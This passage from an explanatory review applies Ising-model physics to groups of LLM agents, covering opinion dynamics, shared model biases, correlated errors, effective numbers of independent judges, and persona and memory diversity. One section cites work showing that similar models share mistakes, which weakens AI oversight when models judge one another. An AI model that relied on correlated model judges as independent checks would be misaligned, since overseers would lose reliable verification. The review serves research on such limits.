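The m² term is zero when the two opposed camps have equal coupling. When the couplings differ, the majority that shares the less conformist model's preference has the advantage. With K₁ = 0.5, K₂ = 2.5 and h = 0.5, for example, the stable states are m = 0.82 and m = −0.16. The m² term also makes m jump at the transition instead of rising continuously. Two models whose preferences cancel on average can therefore still form a population outside the mean-field Ising class.

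Okawa also reports that mixing agents with slightly different temperature settings reduced bias in investment and judging tasks. If coupling is inversely proportional to temperature, as Okawa assumes, replacing a uniform setting of 1.5 with equal shares at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 raises the average coupling by only 0.3 per cent. Most of any real benefit must therefore come from something the equation leaves out.

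*Physics of Agents* includes a larger mixed test, with 32 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 running DeepSeek V4 Flash. The fitted rule predicted the next vote with a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent on political statements and 80 per cent on mathematics, and did about equally well for both models. This suggests that a rule of the same form suits both, but it is weak evidence that the models are interchangeable, because they could follow the same form of rule with quite different couplings or biases.

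### Who influences whom?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, tried to measure the strength of influence between each pair of models by fitting two standard rules for how opinions change. Five agents discussed a fictional person called Noah for 20 rounds, and a separate program scored how positive each message was. In the DeGroot rule, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule adds a pull back towards the agent's first opinion. Its susceptibility parameter is 1 if there is no such pull and 0 if the agent ignores the discussion.

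In the mixed group, each agent ran a different model and the estimated influence was very uneven. But each model had a different starting stance, from strongly positive for DeepSeek V3 to strongly negative for Llama 3.3. He and colleagues tried only one pairing of models with stances, and they acknowledge that others might give different patterns. An apparent difference between two models may therefore come entirely from their starting stances.

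The fitted susceptibilities also suggest that strength and anchoring are not stable traits of a model. Mistral Large had the highest susceptibility in the single-model groups, 0.98, but the lowest in the mixed group, 0.86. GPT-4o mini went from the lowest in the single-model groups, 0.82, to almost 1 in the mixed group. The study measures differences between agents within one conversation, but its results don't show that the models themselves cause them.

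### Models that follow different rules

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, asked whether the rule itself differs between models. They ran separate populations of ten agents on each of six models, with the same personas and topic, subsidies for electric cars. After each of 20 rounds, the agents answered a six-item questionnaire, from which the researchers computed their opinions.

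The Friedkin–Johnsen rule, in which each agent stays anchored to its own first opinion, was the best fit for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash drifted towards a common opinion, and Claude Sonnet 5 was pulled towards the extremes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the leading rules fitted about equally well. In magnetic terms, this anchoring acts like a random field, while a common drift acts like a uniform field. If these fits are right, switching models can change the kind of disorder in a population as well as its strength.

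The evidence that the models follow different rules is weaker than the evidence that they behave differently. On a second topic, the four-day week, the best rule changed for Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5. Doubling the number of agents and rounds changed it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking of the models by how much disagreement remained was more stable, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two topics. All agents in a population ran the same model, so these results do not show what happens when models with different rules talk to one another.

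Some of the change occurred even without discussion. When agents just answered the questionnaire repeatedly, the spread of opinions grew from 0.47 to 0.60 in GPT-4.1 populations and shrank to 0.14 in Claude Opus 5 populations. Anyone who fits a rule only to discussions can mistake this drift for social influence.

The models also differed in how firmly they kept to a persona. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave five agents strongly worded personas in favour of subsidies and five against. After the discussion, all the GPT-4.1 agents were still on their assigned side, compared with 60 per cent of the Claude Opus 5 agents. Without discussion, every agent of both models stayed on its side. Relative to the pull of the group, the same ten personas therefore create a strong random field in GPT-4.1 and a much weaker one in Claude Opus 5.

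## Does a shared base model restore a common universality class?

Agents that run on the same base model and receive the same prompt choose an opinion with the same probability, so they share one response curve, with one coupling K and one bias h. In a population of mixed models, K, h and even the form of the rule can differ permanently between agents. With a shared base model, permanent differences remain only in what stays fixed for each agent, such as its instructions, role and any long-term memory. The order of an agent's messages and the contents of its short memory keep changing as it runs, so those differences are annealed.

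How much this uniformity helps depends on the network. Suppose each agent's context is equally likely to raise or lower its bias by δ. On a complete graph with very many agents, the average opinion then follows the equation for two opposed camps, whether agents keep their contexts or draw new ones for every decision. With δ = 0.5, the threshold rises from K = 1 to K = 1.27 in both cases, and the exponent stays at 1/2. In a finite group, however, lasting contexts leave a chance imbalance, and on a large square lattice they destroy the order. Contexts that are redrawn for every decision only add noise. Copies of one model therefore come closest to a known class when the differences between them are temporary.

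### A shared preference acts as a uniform field

Copies of a model also share its preferences. In a group of N agents, individual preferences with a spread of σ typically leave an average imbalance that shrinks as σ/√N, but a shared bias h does not shrink. With σ = 0.1 and h = 0.01, the shared bias is a tenth of the typical individual difference, but it exceeds the typical imbalance in any group of more than 100 agents.

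A uniform bias removes the symmetric transition. At K = 1, where m is about (3h)^(1/3), a bias of 0.01 gives m = 0.31. With this bias, m rises smoothly from 0.05 at K = 0.8 to 0.68 at K = 1.2 and doesn't vanish below any threshold. An experimenter who could push the bias to either side of zero, for instance by rewording the question, could still locate the critical point and check that m grows as the cube root of h.

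In a small group, chance can outweigh the bias. The bias multiplies the probability of each m by exp(Nhm), while chance alone produces an m of about N^(−1/4) at the threshold. The bias therefore outweighs chance once h exceeds about N^(−3/4), which is 0.03 for 100 agents, 0.006 for 1,000 and 0.00003 for a million. A bias of 0.03 is hard to notice because the agent still chooses its favourite only 51.5 per cent of the time when the others are evenly split. Detecting a bias of h takes more than 1/h² queries, so checking that a model is neutral enough for a group of 1,000 would take over 30,000 queries. De Nobili measured biases as high as 2.8 on a lattice.

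### Do different models lean the same way?

Mixing models from several developers would remove the shared bias only if the models were biased in different directions. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests from real users. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers converted the answers into vectors and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

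Those numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues now describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested. Neither study measured how varied human answers are.

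For a phase transition, counting ideas is more useful than comparing vectors. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 617 of the 750 answers each settled on a single metaphor, and 85 per cent of those used a river. If we treat "river" and "anything else" as two opinions, this is a bias of ½ ln(0.85/0.15), or about 0.87. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have learned a human preference. But the bias would affect a group of agents in the same way whatever its source.

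Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong.

| Data | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

In a third data set, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so models can agree more often than random guessing would predict even if their errors are otherwise independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models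 on legal questions, and those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A plausible wrong option acts as a uniform field, biasing every model susceptible to it toward the same answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right. Their measure is

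κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option and c_exp is the probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. For example, two independent models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65 per cent of them. If they actually agreed on 80 per cent, κ would be 0.42. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the higher κ was. If this trend has continued, a population that mixes today's best models would have more of its bias in common than these older models did.

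### A thousand agents that count as three

Correlation limits how much a larger population can average out. If the choices of any two agents have correlation ρ, the average of N choices has a variance of [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N times that of one choice. Independent agents would have 1/N, so the population is only as steady as

N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent agents. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.3, this effective number is 3.3. A million agents would also count as 3.3, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ.

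A shared bias correlates the answers of copies of a model even if they don't interact. Suppose isolated copies answer many two-option questions, and their bias h favours each option equally often. The correlation ρ between two copies is then the average of tanh²h over the questions, so ρ = 0.3 corresponds to a typical bias of about 0.6. At a bias of 2.8, ρ is 0.985, and the answers of any number of copies amount to little more than one independent answer.

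Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) calculated the effective number for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent.

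Choosing models from different families helps only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 open models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, errors correlated at 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The table applies the formula to both studies.

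| Models compared | Correlation ρ | Effective number for nine | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs, first set | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs, second set | 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 0.33 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, same family | 0.36 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, different families | 0.26 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

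These correlations describe errors on questions with a right answer, and some arise because certain questions are hard for every model. They do not measure h for a particular choice. Copies of a single model should be more strongly correlated than members of a family, unless their answers are very noisy.

The bias can also matter even when the effective number is large. A bias of 0.01 gives isolated copies a correlation of only 0.0001, so 1,000 of them still count as 909 independent copies. But at K = 1, interaction amplifies the same bias until m is about 0.31, compared with 0.19 from chance alone.

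Interaction also creates correlation. A thousand unbiased agents at K = 1 have an average correlation of about 0.036 and are equivalent to 27 independent ones. This effective number grows as √N, whereas a shared bias limits it to a fixed maximum, however large the group. An experimenter can therefore separate the two sources of correlation by comparing groups of different sizes, or by measuring ρ among agents that never see each other's answers.

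### Disturbances that reach every agent

A developer can change every copy of a model at once by updating the model or a system prompt that its agents share. A common news feed can have a similar effect. Chance differences between the choices of N isolated agents move their average by about 1/√N, but a common change of 0.05 in bias moves it by about 0.05 regardless of N. If such changes recur, they give the agents' choices a correlation of about 0.0025, so the average fluctuates at least as much as it would among 400 independent agents, however large the population.

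A single update can overturn a majority that chance would almost never reverse. Suppose 93 per cent of agents hold one opinion in a large, fully connected population with K = 1.5 and no bias. If an update gives every agent a bias of 0.3 against that opinion, the majority collapses, because at this K it can withstand a bias of only 0.21. If half the agents run a different model that did not change, the majority shrinks to about 86 per cent but survives. Mixing models protects a population from an update to one of them even when the models start with the same preferences.

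Frequent disturbances can also change the critical exponents. The Harris argument applies to randomness in time as well as in space. If the coupling varies randomly between time intervals but is the same for every unit, then close to the transition the system averages these variations over its correlation time, which grows as t^(−ν_∥), where t is the distance from the transition. The average then varies by about t^(ν_∥/2), so the disturbances become negligible compared with t only if ν_∥ exceeds 2. This condition does not depend on the dimension d, because every unit receives the same disturbance and a larger system provides no extra averaging. Kinzel derived the condition for directed percolation, which violates it in every dimension. The fully connected models also violate it, since their ν_∥ is 1.

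*Infinite-noise criticality* (Vojta and Hoyos, 2015) shows that in the fully connected contact process, the logarithm of the active share of the population follows a random walk at the threshold, because favourable intervals multiply the share and unfavourable ones divide it. If the logarithm typically changes by one per interval, the active share after 100 intervals averages about 0.08 across runs, almost all of it from a few lucky runs, while in a typical run it is about 0.0003.

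| Fully connected contact process | Steady conditions | Common disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity at the threshold | t^(−1), with t now the time | t^(−1/2) |
| Exponent of the correlation time, ν_∥ | 1 | 2 |
| Exponent of the order parameter, β | 1 | 1 |

The random walk also applies to opinions, because each interval multiplies m by a factor that depends on K − 1 as long as m is small and there is no bias. Just above the threshold, the average size of the majority is proportional to the distance above the threshold, so β is 1 instead of 1/2. The agents' changing environment causes this difference, but an experimenter who averaged many runs could mistake it for a new universality class caused by the agents themselves.

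Common disturbances also shorten the life of collective states. Without them, activity above the threshold lasts for a time that grows exponentially with N. Vazquez, Bonachela and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal Griffiths Phases*, showed that with them it can grow only as a power of N. An unfavourable period of length T has a probability of about exp(−pT), and during it the active share falls as exp(−aT). Activity ends when this share drops below one unit in N, which takes a period of length (ln N)/a. The typical wait for such a period is

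exp(p(ln N)/a) = N^(p/a).

If p/a is 2, a population ten times larger stays active 100 times as long. This is an ordinary Griffiths phase with space and time exchanged, with rare periods in place of rare regions. Vazquez and colleagues found the effect on complete graphs and square lattices but not on chains. *Contact process with temporal disorder* (2016) later reported it on chains too.

Martínez-García, Vazquez and colleagues (2012), in *Temporal disorder in up-down symmetric systems*, tested the fully connected Ising model. Each round, they drew a new K for the whole population, within 0.4 of its average. The threshold stayed at an average K of 1. For averages between 1.01 and 1.10, the time to go from complete consensus to an even split grew as a power of N. On a square lattice, it still grew exponentially.

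None of these studies used AI agents, and model updates fit their assumptions poorly. Agents may decide every few seconds, while updates are usually weeks or months apart, so a group has time to settle after each one. A shared feed that changes every few rounds would fit better. A bias shared by copies of one model would also limit the effect of common disturbances on opinions, because it stops the favoured majority from shrinking to the level of chance. The bias could therefore hide both the ordinary transition and the changes that these disturbances make to it.

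### Can instructions, memories or fine-tuning make copies differ?

The easiest way to make copies of a model differ is to give them different personas. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) tested how long such differences last. In each group run, 25 agents on the same small model discussed a contested question, such as whether immigration should increase, for ten rounds. Every agent had a role, such as nurse or accountant, and a starting stance between −1 and 1, with the stances balanced around zero. The researchers paired each group run with a solo run, in which the same agents saw only their own earlier replies.

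| Condition | Average loss of variance in stance |
|---|---|
| Alone | 44% |
| Small-world network | 70% |
| Two loosely linked blocks | 82% |
| Fully connected | 86% |

The solo agents lost almost all of that variance between the first round and the second. The prompt may explain part of the drop, because only the first-round prompt included an instruction to match the strength of the wording to the agent's stance. Still, the groups ended less varied than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side.

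Balanced personas therefore did not keep these groups balanced. Either a shared bias or chance could have determined the winning side. Repeating each discussion with new random seeds can distinguish the two, because a shared bias would favour the same side every time.

Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of preserving the differences through prompts. In one, each agent had to write an observation from its own role and then reason from it. All three kept more variance than the ordinary groups in most runs, but they usually delayed the loss of half the variance by only about one round. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may hold a persona better.

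A persona can also change an agent's wording more than its ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told their 15 models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. Across all the models, the answers varied along nearly three times as many independent directions as before, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea did fall from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified. Since every model received the same persona, this is evidence that a prompt can weaken a shared bias, but it doesn't show that a prompt can create lasting differences between agents.

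Memory can make copies diverge even if they start with identical instructions. In the naming games of Flint and colleagues, agents remember only their last five encounters, so these differences soon disappear. A memory that accumulates over months could act as quenched disorder. Agents on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post, each have their own memory. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied the network's posts when it had about 2.6 million registered agents. The average content of a day's posts soon became almost constant, but individual posts remained very different from one another. Agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and they showed no sign of converging through interaction.

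The stable average is weak evidence of uniformity. If pairs of posts have an average similarity of s, the average contents of two days with N posts each have a similarity of Ns/[1 + (N − 1)s], provided the mix of topics stays the same. With s = 0.1 and 10,000 posts a day, this is 0.999, although the posts have little in common. The lasting differences between posts are more informative, and in Ising terms they suggest weak coupling. But Li and colleagues measured what agents wrote about, and agents can share an opinion while writing about different things. The study also did not control the agents' models and instructions, so memory may have had little to do with the differences. Agents influenced one another much more strongly in Fadel and colleagues' experiment, where every agent had to answer the same question after reading its neighbours.

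The evidence on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, is indirect. In the Hugging Face data of Kim and colleagues, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures gave the same wrong answer about 40 per cent of the time. A shared developer and architecture raised this to about 54 per cent, so such models still often differed. However, models with the same architecture need not start from the same trained weights. Agreement was far higher between two more closely related Llama models, one text-only and one that also processes images, which gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time.

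Fine-tuning can also make models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models. A direct test would be to fine-tune one base model on several data sets and measure K and h for each version. If only h varied and its average was zero, the h values would form a random field. If h shifted in the same direction in every version, fine-tuning would have replaced one shared bias with another.
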